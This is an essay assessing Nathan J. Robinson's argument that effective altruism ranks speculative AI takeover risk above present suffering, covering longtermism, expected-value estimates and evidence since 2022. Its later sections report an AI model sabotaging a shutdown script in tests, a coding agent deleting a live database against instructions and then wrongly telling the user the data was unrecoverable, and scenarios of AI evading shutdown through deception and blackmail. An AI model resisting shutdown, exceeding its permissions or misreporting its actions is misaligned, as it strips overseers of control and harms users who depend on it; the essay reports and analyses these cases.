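# Nathan J. Robinson's argument that effective altruism puts speculative AI risk above present suffering

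## Effective altruism's turn toward AI, and Robinson's reason for writing

Effective altruism is a movement, begun around 2010, whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Its early causes were malaria, parasitic worms and extreme poverty. By 2022 several of its leading thinkers and organisations ranked AI risk first, meaning here the danger that AI systems escape human control and cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. In September of that year, Nathan J. Robinson attacked that ranking and the movement itself in *Defective Altruism*, an essay in the magazine Current Affairs.

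Robinson founded the magazine Current Affairs with Oren Nimni in 2015, using $16,607 from a Kickstarter campaign. According to its *About Us* page, the magazine has since been funded by subscriptions, purchases and readers' donations, with no advertising. Robinson is its editor in chief, and his books include *Why You Should Be a Socialist* and, with Noam Chomsky, *The Myth of American Idealism*. His politics matter to the dispute because he accepts effective altruism's starting point but rejects nearly everything the movement built on it. "I am a socialist because I am a lowercase effective altruist," he told the intellectual historian Émile P. Torres, another critic of the movement, in a 2023 conversation published in Current Affairs as *Why Effective Altruism and "Longtermism" Are Toxic Ideologies*. By "lowercase" he meant caring about other people and trying to do it well.

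### From the drowning child to the Wall Street job

Effective altruism starts from an argument that the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer published in the early 1970s. Singer imagines someone walking home in a new suit who sees a small child drowning in a shallow pond. Almost anyone would wade in to save the child, even though it would ruin the suit. But children elsewhere are also dying, and the price of a suit, given to the right charity, could help save them. Singer holds that distance makes no moral difference, so anyone who would ruin the suit to save the child in the pond should, to be consistent, give up comparable luxuries to help children far away.

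That settles whether to give, but not where. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded, set out to find which charities save lives and at what cost, and the differences turned out to be very large. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Benjamin Todd describes data on effective health treatments in which the best did about 60 times as much good per dollar as the median. He adds that errors in the original analysis inflated the top result, though the top treatments stayed on top after the correction. Todd also writes that health agencies in Britain and the United States will spend over $1 million to save a life, while GiveWell has identified charities that can save a child's life for $3,000. Robinson writes in *Defective Altruism* that he first heard this pitch around 2013 and found it rather compelling, and that GiveWell's project made sense to him.

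The same arithmetic put Robinson off when effective altruists applied it to jobs. At a graduate student party, he heard an effective altruist tell a law student that she should not become a public defender. The man argued that someone else would fill the post and do much the same work, but if she joined a corporate firm and gave most of her salary to an anti-malaria charity, she would save lives that her replacement at the firm would not. Effective altruists call taking a high-paid job in order to donate "earning to give." As Robinson remembers it, the law student grew angry, and the man took her anger as a sign that she could not face the logic.

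William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders, also gave this advice, in an early talk titled "Want an ethical career? Become a banker." He and Todd founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation named for the number of hours in a typical career. It favourably profiled Sam Bankman-Fried, who had taken up earning to give and made a fortune in cryptocurrency. MacAskill later conceded that giving the idea so much prominence "may have been a mistake."

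### How the reasoning reached AI

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may live then. Singer asks why a child far away in space should count for less, and Robinson said in the Current Affairs conversation that longtermists ask the same about a child born a thousand or a million years from now. Todd illustrates the moral premise with broken glass left in a forest. If a child cuts a foot on it, the injury seems no less bad if it happens a century later.

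Hilary Greaves and MacAskill give a stricter, academic version of the argument in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a working paper from September 2019. They start from two assumptions. The first is that all consequences of an action matter equally whenever they occur, after allowing for how predictable they are. If well-being lost even 1 percent of its weight each year, everything after the first century would carry only a little over a third of the total weight, and the argument would fail.

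The second assumption is about how many people will live in the future. Suppose civilisation has a 1 percent chance of lasting the billion years or so that Earth stays habitable, with about 10 billion people living in each century. Those 10 million centuries would contain 10¹⁷ people. Multiplying that by the 1 percent probability gives an expected value of 10¹⁵, or a quadrillion, future people, which is roughly 100,000 for each person alive today.

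From there Greaves and MacAskill concluded that in judging an action one can often ignore, in the first instance, its effects over the next 100 or even 1,000 years. Robinson quotes their line "Short-run effects act as little more than tie-breakers," which comes from the older draft. In the revision, *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), they limit the thesis to the most important decisions people face today, and argue that in those decisions every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future. They add that they do not think the available near-term benefits are small in absolute terms. This claim is more careful, but a philanthropist who followed it would still fund much the same causes.

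To choose which problems to work on, 80,000 Hours compares them on three measures, which it sets out in its *Starter guide* (2022): scale (how many people the problem affects), neglectedness (how few are already working on it) and solvability, which effective altruists also call tractability (how easy it is to make progress). Counting future people enormously increases the scale of problems that would affect them. Todd argues that these problems are also more neglected, since people not yet born cannot vote, buy things or stand up for themselves.

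The third measure is hard to apply because the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to trace long before a thousand years are up. Extinction is an exception because it is permanent, so anything that lowers the chance of it now keeps its value for as long as humanity would otherwise have lasted. This is why the movement is interested in existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Todd compares a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second is about 1 percent worse if only people alive today count, but incomparably worse if future generations count as well.

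Part of the case for prioritizing extinction risk does not depend on the far future. In the *Starter guide*, 80,000 Hours guesses that the chance of extinction in the next century is 3 percent or more. With 10 billion people alive at mid-century, a 3 percent chance means about 300 million expected deaths, which 80,000 Hours thinks is probably more than malaria and the other diseases of poverty will cause over the same period. It concedes that the researchers whose estimates it relies on chose the field because they thought the risks were large.

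The *Starter guide* justifies singling out AI among threats to civilisation by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Humans are much weaker than chimpanzees but control their fate through intelligence, and something far more intelligent than humans might come to control human fate in the same way. The guide also cites a 2017 survey of about 350 AI researchers, who gave a 75 percent chance of machines outdoing humans at all work tasks by the end of the century and, if that happened, a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Multiplied together, these give about a 4 percent chance of such an outcome. The researchers' answers on timing varied widely with the wording of the question, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges.

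Greaves and MacAskill estimated how many lives would be saved by spending $100 on AI safety (research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophe). They assumed at least a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century, well under the researchers' figure, and supposed that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1 percent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. On those assumptions, $1 billion would reduce the risk by one in 100,000, and $100 would reduce it by one in a trillion. The value of that reduction depends on how many people are still to come, so they tried three figures. The table gives the expected number of lives that each $100 would save or add. For comparison, bednets against malaria save about 0.025 lives per $100.

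| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives (main estimate) | 10¹⁸ (low) | 10¹⁴ (restricted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing extinction-level pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

AI safety is the only one of the three that beats bednets in every column, but it also has the least evidence for its figures. Asteroid detection has a known cost and a record of past surveys, whereas Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for AI safety, and the 1 percent is their own estimate. On the restricted count of future people, they would have to be too optimistic by a factor of 4,000 for bednets to match AI safety. On the larger counts, the factor is tens of millions or more, and the result depends almost entirely on the size of the future population. They also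 call neglectedness crucial, and say they are not sure the argument would still hold in a world that already spent a tenth of its income on such projects.

### The list Robinson read

80,000 Hours had gone through these steps in public over more than a decade. Todd says global health came first, then factory farming, then future generations and pandemics, and then AI in 2016, the year a neural network mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected. According to *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, a page on an effective altruism reference site, the organisation that year scored AI risk as over a thousand times more promising to work on than health in poor countries, under baseline assumptions that readers could change in a quiz.

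By the time Robinson looked, in 2022, its "highest priority areas" were, in order:

1. artificial intelligence
2. research into which problems deserve priority
3. building effective altruism
4. pandemics, above all those that could end the species

Nuclear security, better institutional decision-making and extreme climate change sat in a second tier, where 80,000 Hours guessed that one more worker would achieve somewhat less. It placed climate change there because the world was already spending over $640 billion a year on the problem, so a newcomer would add little, and because it thought other risks threatened humanity's long-run survival more. Robinson found the list absurd, and its second and third entries nearly as absurd as the first. In August 2022, the month before his essay, Benjamin Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022) introduced the organisation's longest problem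 profile to date, on the danger that Robinson would single out.

The list has since moved further in the same direction. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), 80,000 Hours dropped "meta" problems, such as priorities research and movement-building, and put AI-enabled power grabs near the top. Its current guide, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, ranks the risks of advanced AI highest. The list does not bind the whole movement, whose own introduction, *What are the best ways to help others?*, still names global poverty and animal suffering among the things its members work on. But 80,000 Hours exists to steer careers, and Robinson thought the harm lay there.

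Robinson's example of the turn toward AI is Karnofsky, who helped to start GiveWell and later moved from poverty to AI. In a passage that Robinson quotes in *Defective Altruism*, Karnofsky explains that he now spends his time on "speculative future technologies" instead of proven, cheap ways of helping people on low incomes, "because I think the stakes are just that high." He still thinks the earlier work is "one of the best things to work on." Karnofsky therefore used the word "speculative" before Robinson did, and he admits that he gave up one kind of work for the other. He believed he was applying expected value correctly, while Robinson thought the change showed how far the method could carry a sensible person from people in need.

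### September 2022

Robinson wrote when the movement was at its most visible. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* had come out that summer to wide and often friendly coverage. Effective altruist causes had some $46 billion in commitments, most of which Robinson suspected came from the same few billionaires. He later told Torres, in the Current Affairs conversation, that the two of them had spent so much effort on these ideas because "they threaten to have some success." He most feared their success with idealistic young people, who might otherwise have joined unions, climate campaigns and other left-wing movements.

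Two events soon after publication changed how the essay reads. The first was OpenAI's release of ChatGPT about two months later, at the end of November 2022. When Robinson wrote the essay, the AI that had impressed him was an image generator, which he had asked for cars in the style of the architect Antoni Gaudí. Few readers outside the field had yet talked with a program that could answer fluently on almost any subject.

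The other event was the collapse of Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX. Robinson puts Bankman-Fried's fortune at $22.5 billion in the essay, then adds in an update that Bankman-Fried had since lost 94 percent of his wealth in a single day. FTX declared bankruptcy in mid-November. The philosopher Alice Crary (2023) recounts that MacAskill advised Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate, to earn to give in 2012. MacAskill had also advised the exchange's charitable Future Fund, which had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill's main organisation. Robinson predicts in his update that the crash "may well prove a major blow" to the movement's funding.

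## Robinson's argument in "Defective Altruism"

Robinson never sets out his case against ranking AI first in one place. It runs through the second half of *Defective Altruism* and several of its fifteen notes, among jokes about the Terminator films. He admits that he finds it hard to present his opponents' argument fairly, because he thinks it is "so unpersuasive and stupid." Put in order, and at its strongest, his own argument goes like this:

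1. Moral priorities should rest on what is happening now and what there is good reason to expect.
2. A good reason to expect a dangerous new technology would include an account of how someone could build it.
3. People who warn of an AI takeover have no such account. They have stories, trends in what computers can already do, and probabilities they made up.
4. So a takeover is not a credible danger.
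5. People who exist have a stronger claim to help than people who might never be born.
6. Preventing extinction comes before everything else only if those possible people count as much as living ones.
7. So preventing extinction would not deserve first place even if a takeover were a credible danger.
8. Either way, effective altruists are wrong to put AI risk above poverty, disease, war and climate change.

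Steps 1 to 4 concern the facts about AI, and steps 5 to 7 concern ethics. Robinson needs only the factual argument or the ethical one to succeed. Step 6 is the weakest, because an AI takeover could also kill everyone now alive.

### Whether a takeover is credible

Robinson summarizes the reasoning he rejects as follows. Growing computing power will make machines as intelligent as humans, and the machines will then improve themselves until they are superintelligent, meaning far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. If people have programmed them badly, nobody will be able to stop them. He points to *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, for detailed versions of this argument. He complains that people who argue this way put less effort into showing that a superintelligent computer is possible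 than into describing the havoc it could cause.

Those who warn about AI often compare it to nuclear weapons. They argue that anyone living before the atom bomb would have wanted controls in place before somebody built one. Robinson replies that early atomic scientists disagreed about whether a bomb was feasible, but those who thought it was could explain how to build it. He finds no such explanation in the warnings about AI. In a note, he cites the computer scientist Erik J. Larson, author of *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, who says that theories of minds emerging from technology, unlike nuclear chain reactions, "aren't testable."

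The comparison with nuclear weapons suits Robinson better for 1939 than for 1933. In 1933, five years before the discovery of fission, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction but did not know which element would sustain one, so he could not have supplied a bomb design. But he did have a mechanism that other physicists could examine, and it is fair to ask whether AI-risk writers had at least that.

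Robinson quotes a passage from *The Precipice*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, which is the closest his essay comes to describing a mechanism for AI risk. Ord argues that a sufficiently intelligent system built to maximize its reward would resist being switched off, because it could collect little reward afterwards. For the same reason, it would resist changes to its goals and try to acquire more resources. It would not need to feel fear or resentment to do any of this. Robinson replies that the passage reads like dystopian fiction, but he does not say which step of the argument fails.

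Robinson has a better answer when he discusses the computer-generated pictures of cats in hoodies that 80,000 Hours had used to illustrate the progress of AI. He says better pictures show only that computers are getting better at making pictures. Calculators beat humans at arithmetic without turning against them, and a portrait does not come to life however realistic it is. An image generator's successor would become the machine that people fear only if it could do everything humans can do, did not care whether they live, and was impossible to unplug. Better pictures of cats are some evidence for the first condition but none for the other two.

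This still leaves Ord's argument intact for any machine that is a single-minded maximizer. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* makes the objection more precise. Commercial pressure and training may well favour AI systems that are "goal-directed" in some sense, but perhaps not in the sense that implies a drive to control everything. AI Impacts grants that a system which always maximizes one fixed measure would, for many such measures, soon have a reason to control everything. But a program that books flights also has a goal, and pursuing it doesn't require control of the rest of the world. So although Robinson makes his point about aims with a joke about paintings, the point is reasonable.

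Robinson objects that probabilities hide the lack of a theory. In his parody, someone concedes that the risk may be small, say 2 percent, and then asks whether anyone wants to take it. The objection matters more given how longtermists calculate, because when a quadrillion future lives are at stake, almost any probability above zero will put AI first, and an unverifiable guess can determine the ranking. Greaves and MacAskill are open to this criticism because they had no hard evidence for their estimate of what AI safety spending achieves.

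People who refuse to estimate the probability of AI takeover still have to decide what to work on. Robinson's comparison of AI takeover to monsters under the bed makes sense only if takeover is very unlikely, and his only argument for that is the lack of a design. His objection to confident estimates also applies to a confident estimate of nearly zero.

At least one researcher on the other side of the debate shared part of Robinson's complaint. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel thinks working on AI is among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny for the investment they attracted. Apart from Bostrom's book and essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, he found very little written on how an AI accident could cause an existential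 catastrophe.

### Brains, digital neurons and expert opinion

80,000 Hours had also argued that computers should in principle be able to automate anything humans do, because a powerful enough computer should be able to simulate a human brain. Robinson replies in a note that this does not seem true to him, because simulating a brain would require a far more detailed understanding of how brains work.

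Robinson then turns to a thought experiment in which Karnofsky imagines replacing the neurons in his brain, one by one, with electronic devices that receive and send exactly the same signals. Karnofsky reasons that his behaviour would never change, so he would never remark that his thoughts were growing dimmer. He concludes that the fully digital brain would be as conscious as the original. Robinson objects that Karnofsky assumes what he is trying to prove, that machines can do everything neurons do.

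The thought experiment does assume that, but Karnofsky uses it to argue about consciousness. He discusses feasibility in the *Digital People FAQ* on his blog, Cold Takes, where he says that nobody can make digital people today, that scientists know relatively little about what the brain does, and that the technology may turn out to be impossible. He would bet that it is possible, and says AI might arrive first and speed up the research needed to create it. In his account, then, dangerous AI does not depend on simulating a brain, so Robinson could still be wrong about AI even if he is entirely right about brains. *Digital people*, an essay on Karnofsky's proposal, considers the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that the brain's chemistry matters too much for silicon to replace it. It also raises the possibility that advanced AI would do most tasks more efficiently than simulated humans.

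Larson gives Robinson a more direct objection. In an interview that Robinson quotes, Larson says that researchers have no clue how to build the systems that futurists call imminent, and that doing so may take a conceptual invention nobody can foresee. He also said in Farsight's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?* that the field's current path would not lead to human-level intelligence any time soon. Progress in AI could prove this forecast wrong.

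Robinson expects readers to object that he is no expert, so he cites Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical AI team. Google forced her out after she produced a paper on how its AI projects could reinforce social injustice. When Robinson told her he was sceptical of the "hypothetical superintelligent computer monster," she replied that he was correct and that effective altruists were selling "bullshit." Her reply shows that an expert can dismiss the threat, but she gives no technical reason in the remarks he quotes. Russell, who is also an expert, wrote one of the detailed cases for the danger that Robinson names.

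### Whether preventing extinction would come first

In *Defective Altruism*, Robinson cares more that the humans who do exist have good lives than that humanity exists forever. "Let the manatees have the planet, I say!" he writes. This challenges the largest number in the longtermist calculation, the quadrillion possible people. If nobody is wronged when a happy person is never born, the calculation should leave those people out.

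Torres explains the disagreement in the 2023 conversation with Robinson in Current Affairs. On the utilitarian view, people matter as containers for well-being, and, other consequences aside, a happy person's death is intrinsically no different from a happy person never being born. Utilitarians therefore regard the people who would never exist as a much larger loss in an extinction than the 8 billion who would die. Torres finds this very implausible and notes that philosophers disagree about it.

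Robinson acknowledges in a note that MacAskill considers this intuition and rejects it because he thinks it leads to a logical paradox. In a common version, a couple can have a child now who will suffer from migraines, or wait a few months and have a different child who will not. If creating a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, then having either child seems to leave the world exactly as good as having no child would. The two choices should therefore be equally good, yet waiting is plainly better. One possible reply is that "neither better nor worse" does not have to mean "exactly as good." Robinson offers no reply of his own and refers readers to a critical review of MacAskill's book.

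Even if Robinson is right about the unborn, he still has to account for the risk to the 8 billion people alive now. At the 2 percent chance he parodies, an AI takeover that killed everyone would mean 160 million expected deaths among them. Torres says that about 15,000 children die every day of hunger-related illness. That is a high figure, but at that rate nearly 550 million would die over a century. The chance of such a takeover in the same century would have to be about 7 percent to match that number in expected deaths.

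Neither total shows how many deaths a donation could prevent, which is what a donor would most want to know. Still, the comparison is close enough that the probability of a takeover matters a great deal. Robinson's ethical argument removes the enormous multiplier from the case for AI safety, but his conclusion that AI safety should not be the top priority also requires a takeover to be unlikely or too hard to prevent.

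### The "pivotal generation" and the right amount of good

In another note, Robinson argues that people alive now are the "pivotal generation," with a particular responsibility for especially pressing problems, and that if they solve these problems, their descendants will be free to worry about the long term. He told Torres much the same in Current Affairs: "We'll deal with that future when we get to it." That is sensible advice about colonizing other galaxies, but not about extinction, which would leave nobody to deal with the future later. Proponents of AI safety also fear a takeover within this century.

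The phrase probably comes from Henry Shue, an Oxford moral philosopher whom Robinson later interviewed in *The World Needs Many New Climate Activists Right Now* (Current Affairs, 2023). In *The Pivotal Generation*, Shue calls people alive now pivotal "with regard to climate change" and stresses that their response will have effects for millennia. So Shue's case for acting now relies partly on the far future, which Robinson wants to leave to later generations.

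Robinson can accept Shue's argument without becoming a longtermist. A duty not to ruin the climate for whoever comes later does not imply a duty to maximize the number of future people. This distinction fits his preference, in the conversation with Torres, for the older idea of intergenerational justice. But if he accepts Shue's argument, he cannot dismiss a problem only because it is far in the future.

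He also appeals to special obligations, the duties that come from people's relationships. He says that as an American citizen he has a particular duty to try to stop his country from committing atrocities, and that he might owe something to his neighbours as well. This contradicts Singer's claim that distance makes no moral difference. Taken far enough, the appeal to special obligations would weaken the claims of poor people abroad as well as those of people in the far future, so Robinson cannot rely on it heavily while also demanding good food and housing for everyone on Earth.

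Robinson's broadest objection is to maximizing itself. He told Torres that nobody should ever maximize anything, because that is how cancer works, and that people should "get the right amount" of things instead. This rule is too strong to fit his own view in *Defective Altruism*, where he says he believes the long-term project of replacing capitalist institutions is ultimately the best way to maximize human flourishing.

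Alice Crary makes a more thorough case in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*. She rejects consequentialism, the view that an action is right if it produces the best consequences, and argues that talk of doing the "most good" is confused. If she is right, 80,000 Hours could not fix its list by moving AI down, because there is no single scale of good on which to rank the problems. But Robinson's subtitle, which calls socialism "the most effective altruism," would then be confused too. He would do better to say that some needs are plainly more urgent than others, which requires no common unit of good.

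### The harms of computing that worried him

Robinson did see dangers in AI in 2022. He called the future of some technologies "absolutely terrifying" and had already written about the American military's work on drone swarms, groups of flying robots that can select and destroy a target. Drawing on an article by the AI engineer Ryan Metz, he expected fake images and videos to become easier to make and harder to spot, which would worsen misinformation. He also thought that dangerous weapons would become easier for ordinary people to produce, and that many people, including artists and designers, would lose their jobs to automation. Gebru added predictive policing, remote killing and the use of AI to make oil and gas companies more efficient.

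Robinson predicted that within decades computers would write new Beatles songs indistinguishable from real ones. He accepted that computers would produce more and more impressive work, but denied that this would give them purposes of their own. In nearly all the harms he took seriously, people use the machines against other people, or employers use them to replace workers.

"Worst of all," Robinson writes, the takeover stories distract from the real problems that more powerful computing will cause. In the interview he quotes, Larson similarly complains that predictions of humans' imminent replacement discourage people from fixing their own society. Neither offers evidence that fear of a takeover has reduced concern about fakes or drones. Some of Robinson's worries also overlap with those of 80,000 Hours. He lists easier access to dangerous weapons, and its priorities include engineered pandemics.

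### Socialism as the alternative

Robinson thinks that whether computing brings lives of ease or something awful depends largely on the political system people live under. He therefore proposes joining the socialist movement instead of effective altruism. He considers the right priorities obvious: stopping war, fascism and environmental destruction, and giving everyone good housing, food, healthcare and education.

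He contrasts this with the advice in the movement's best-known books. MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* ends by telling readers to give regularly, plan how to bring effective altruism into their lives, join the community and tell others about it. Singer's *The Life You Can Save* has a similar seven-point plan, whose political step is to ask representatives to direct foreign aid to the world's poorest people. Robinson notes that MacAskill's book and Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do* never mention labour campaigns such as Fight for 15 or Justice for Janitors. He would have the state tax bankers rather than persuade them to donate, which would not depend on their staying generous for thirty years.

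Effective altruists could accept all of this as a claim about what works. The philosopher Brian Berkey makes that point in a paper that Robinson discusses. Robinson agrees that a socialist effective altruist is possible in theory, but says the movement as it exists shows little interest in politics. One reason, he told Torres in Current Affairs, is that nobody can measure what a single person adds to a political movement, so such work is hard to fit into a method that compares individual contributions.

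That is a weakness in the method, but it also makes Robinson's alternative hard to assess. He demands good evidence before anyone works on AI, yet he doesn't estimate how likely socialists are to succeed, or how soon. Unlike a hypothetical superintelligence, socialism has a history that people can study, but he does not examine it in the essay.

### Manatees, climate change and the demand for proof

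Robinson lists "species-threatening climate change" among the best reasons to be a socialist. This is an odd reason for him to give, since he is willing to let humans die out and leave the planet to the manatees. If human extinction is no great loss in itself, the threat to the species should add little to the case for acting on climate change.

Robinson relies on Torres for much of his account of longtermism, but Torres does not support the phrase either. *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021), an earlier Current Affairs essay by Torres, opens with a remark by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn that climate change will not be an existential risk without a runaway scenario, in which warming feeds on itself. Torres calls the remark perplexing. But in the 2023 conversation, Torres tells Robinson that climate change will almost certainly not cause human extinction and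 that a runaway greenhouse effect is very improbable. By then Torres largely agrees with Tallinn on the facts, but objects to using extinction as the test of what matters.

Robinson could drop the phrase and lose nothing important. Climate change is urgent because of what it does to people, whether or not humanity survives. But he would then have to judge an AI takeover by the same standard, and a takeover that killed everyone would also do people terrible harm.

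The other difficulty is Robinson's demand for proof. He writes that before panicking about monsters under the bed, "you should always ask for proof." Proponents of AI safety say that people must prevent a takeover before it happens, and full proof of the danger would be the takeover itself. Taken literally, his demand would rule out preparing for any unprecedented catastrophe.

He does not apply it that strictly elsewhere. For the atom bomb, he asks only for an explanation of how to build one, which physicists could give before any bomb existed. He praises 80,000 Hours for warning about pandemics long before COVID-19 and approves of its proposals to limit the engineering of dangerous pathogens, although no engineered pandemic has ever threatened all of humanity. He seems to accept precautions against a new threat when its mechanism is well enough understood.

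Robinson does not say what evidence, short of a takeover, would persuade him that the mechanism is real in the case of AI. An obvious candidate would be a system that resisted shutdown or deceived its operators during a test, as Ord's argument predicts, while people could still switch it off.

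## Is the danger speculative? Replies, evidence since 2022 and Robinson's later writing

In September 2022 Robinson could fairly say that people who feared an AI takeover were reasoning about machines that did not exist. AI systems have since become far more capable, and some have resisted shutdown in tests. Nobody has seen a takeover, so people still have to infer the risk from evidence like this. Robinson has grown much more worried about AI, though mostly about what people and companies will do with it.

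### Why a machine might resist shutdown

Some effective altruists who discussed the essay when it was published found its dismissal of AI risk unhelpful but unsurprising, and argued instead about earning to give. The writing Robinson was attacking contains better replies to him.

In *Defective Altruism*, Robinson calls "artificial intelligence" a misleading name for something that is "unintelligent and doesn't understand what it's doing." Ord's argument about shutdown works whether or not Robinson is right. A chess program has no feelings about its queen, but it protects the queen because losing it makes winning less likely. A system could avoid shutdown for the same kind of reason, without being conscious. It would need a goal that it pursues over long periods, enough knowledge of its situation to anticipate the shutdown, and some means of preventing it.

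In a passage that Robinson quotes as an example of storytelling, Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could win human allies through deception, blackmail or sincere promises of good treatment later. The allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names, and the authorities would have trouble spotting an "AI headquarters" that officially belonged to people. This is a story, as Robinson says, but it does answer his remark about a computer that nobody can unplug, because people can unplug only the machines they can identify and reach. Karnofsky's scenario doesn't show that an AI system would try any of this, or that it would succeed.

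Nate Soares, one of the most pessimistic researchers on AI risk, argues that AI could kill us without being hostile. On the podcast Clearer Thinking he said that if powerful AI systems care nothing for people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." His host asked why we shouldn't take hope from the fact that ChatGPT and Claude mostly seem to be trying to help. This objection is better than any in Robinson's essay because it appeals to how real systems behave. But helpfulness in ordinary conversation is weak evidence of how a system with much more power and a reason to disobey would behave.

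Robinson could also have found the argument in the work of Torres, who rejects longtermism but still fears superintelligence. In August 2022, a month before Robinson's essay, Torres urged readers of Salon to take the case for a superintelligence catastrophe "very seriously," because even a low probability of total annihilation makes the risk "sky-high." This is nearly the reasoning that Robinson parodies with his 2 percent. Torres added that a superintelligence able to wipe out humans could destroy the whole biosphere, which would include the manatees Robinson mentions.

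### What AI systems have done since

In 2022, Robinson predicted that programs would write convincing new Beatles songs "within decades." About two years later he interviewed Garrison Lovely, a journalist who had written the cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin's special issue on AI. In the published conversation, *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, Robinson says he has been experimenting with music generators and that they can set a user's lyrics to music "indistinguishable" from recordings of the 1920s. His prediction didn't rule out such fast progress, and scratchy old recordings are probably easier to imitate than the Beatles, but he seems to have expected a longer wait.

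Robinson had also asked how anyone could build the machines that people feared, and Lovely gave him a partial answer. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest, and researchers saw that such networks kept improving with more data and computing power. Earlier systems needed data that people had labelled by hand, such as a picture of a cat with the word "cat" under it. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text, so developers could train it on huge amounts of unlabelled writing from the internet. Lovely said that progress could become very fast if AI systems take over parts of AI research.

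Larson, whom Robinson cited in 2022, thought human-level AI might need a conceptual invention that nobody could foresee. Much of the progress since then has come from enlarging and refining existing methods. Lovely told Robinson that experts had consistently underestimated the speed of progress, including how soon AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, when each solved five of the six problems. AI systems have since proved research results that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

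This makes Robinson's comparison with pocket calculators hard to defend, because a calculator only does arithmetic, while the same general-purpose model can write proofs, software and song lyrics. But his point about motives still holds, since a system can be brilliant at mathematics and also stop when someone tells it to.

Researchers can test whether an AI system will let itself be shut down. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave OpenAI's model o3 simple mathematics problems. Partway through, the researchers warned o3 that its computer would shut down when it asked for the next problem. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the script that would have turned the computer off. When the researchers explicitly instructed it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs.

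Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a more mundane explanation. o3 also had instructions to finish the problems, and it was unclear which instructions took priority. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. That counts against any deep urge to survive, but Ord never claimed there would be one. He argued that having a task to finish is reason enough for a system to avoid shutdown. It is more reassuring that one clearer sentence fixed the problem, since that would not have worked on a system that pursued its goal regardless of instructions.

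AI agents, which take actions on a computer instead of only answering questions, have also disobeyed people outside the laboratory. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. This looks more like recklessness than a bid for power, but it shows that a plain instruction may not restrain an agent with access to real systems.

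An agent like that could do enormous damage if people gave it control of something more important than a database. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that AI could accidentally contribute to millions of deaths, for instance through an autonomous nuclear weapons system, but that such accidents are more likely with flawed and fairly stupid systems than with superintelligent ones. On that view, the Replit incident is a better guide to the danger than Ord's maximizer.

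A takeover would require much more than either case shows. AI systems would have to pursue their own aims for long periods, hide this from the people testing them, and gather resources faster than anyone could respond. Lovely, who takes the danger seriously, told Robinson that the subject is "inherently speculative" because nobody knows what future systems will be able to do. Robinson's word "speculative" therefore still fits a takeover, but no longer fits the claims that machines can become widely capable and that they sometimes resist their operators.

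### What the experts think

In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One group gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. Another group gave a median estimate of 10 percent for the chance that humans' inability to control AI would cause such an outcome.

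The second figure should be smaller, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. Differences in wording and between the groups may explain some of the gap, but researchers clearly do not have settled probabilities, which supports Robinson's complaint about hunches presented as numbers. Only about 15 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and those who were worried may have been more likely to respond. Even so, the survey makes it hard to treat the fear as peculiar to Oxford philosophers.

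The same year, according to Brauner and Chan's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), more than 100 AI professors signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war." A critical reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), asked whether a democratic majority for creating such systems exists anywhere. It recommended institutions to reduce AI's existing risks and prepare for new ones, and it endorsed precautions against dangers that have not yet appeared. Robinson had set a stricter standard of proof in 2022.

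In September 2026 the warnings came from inside the AI companies. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives," Fortune (2026) reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, agreed that people at the company really believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance of that happening within ten years above 10 percent. Franzen (2026) adds in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote days later that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months, a time frame that will let people check his warning.

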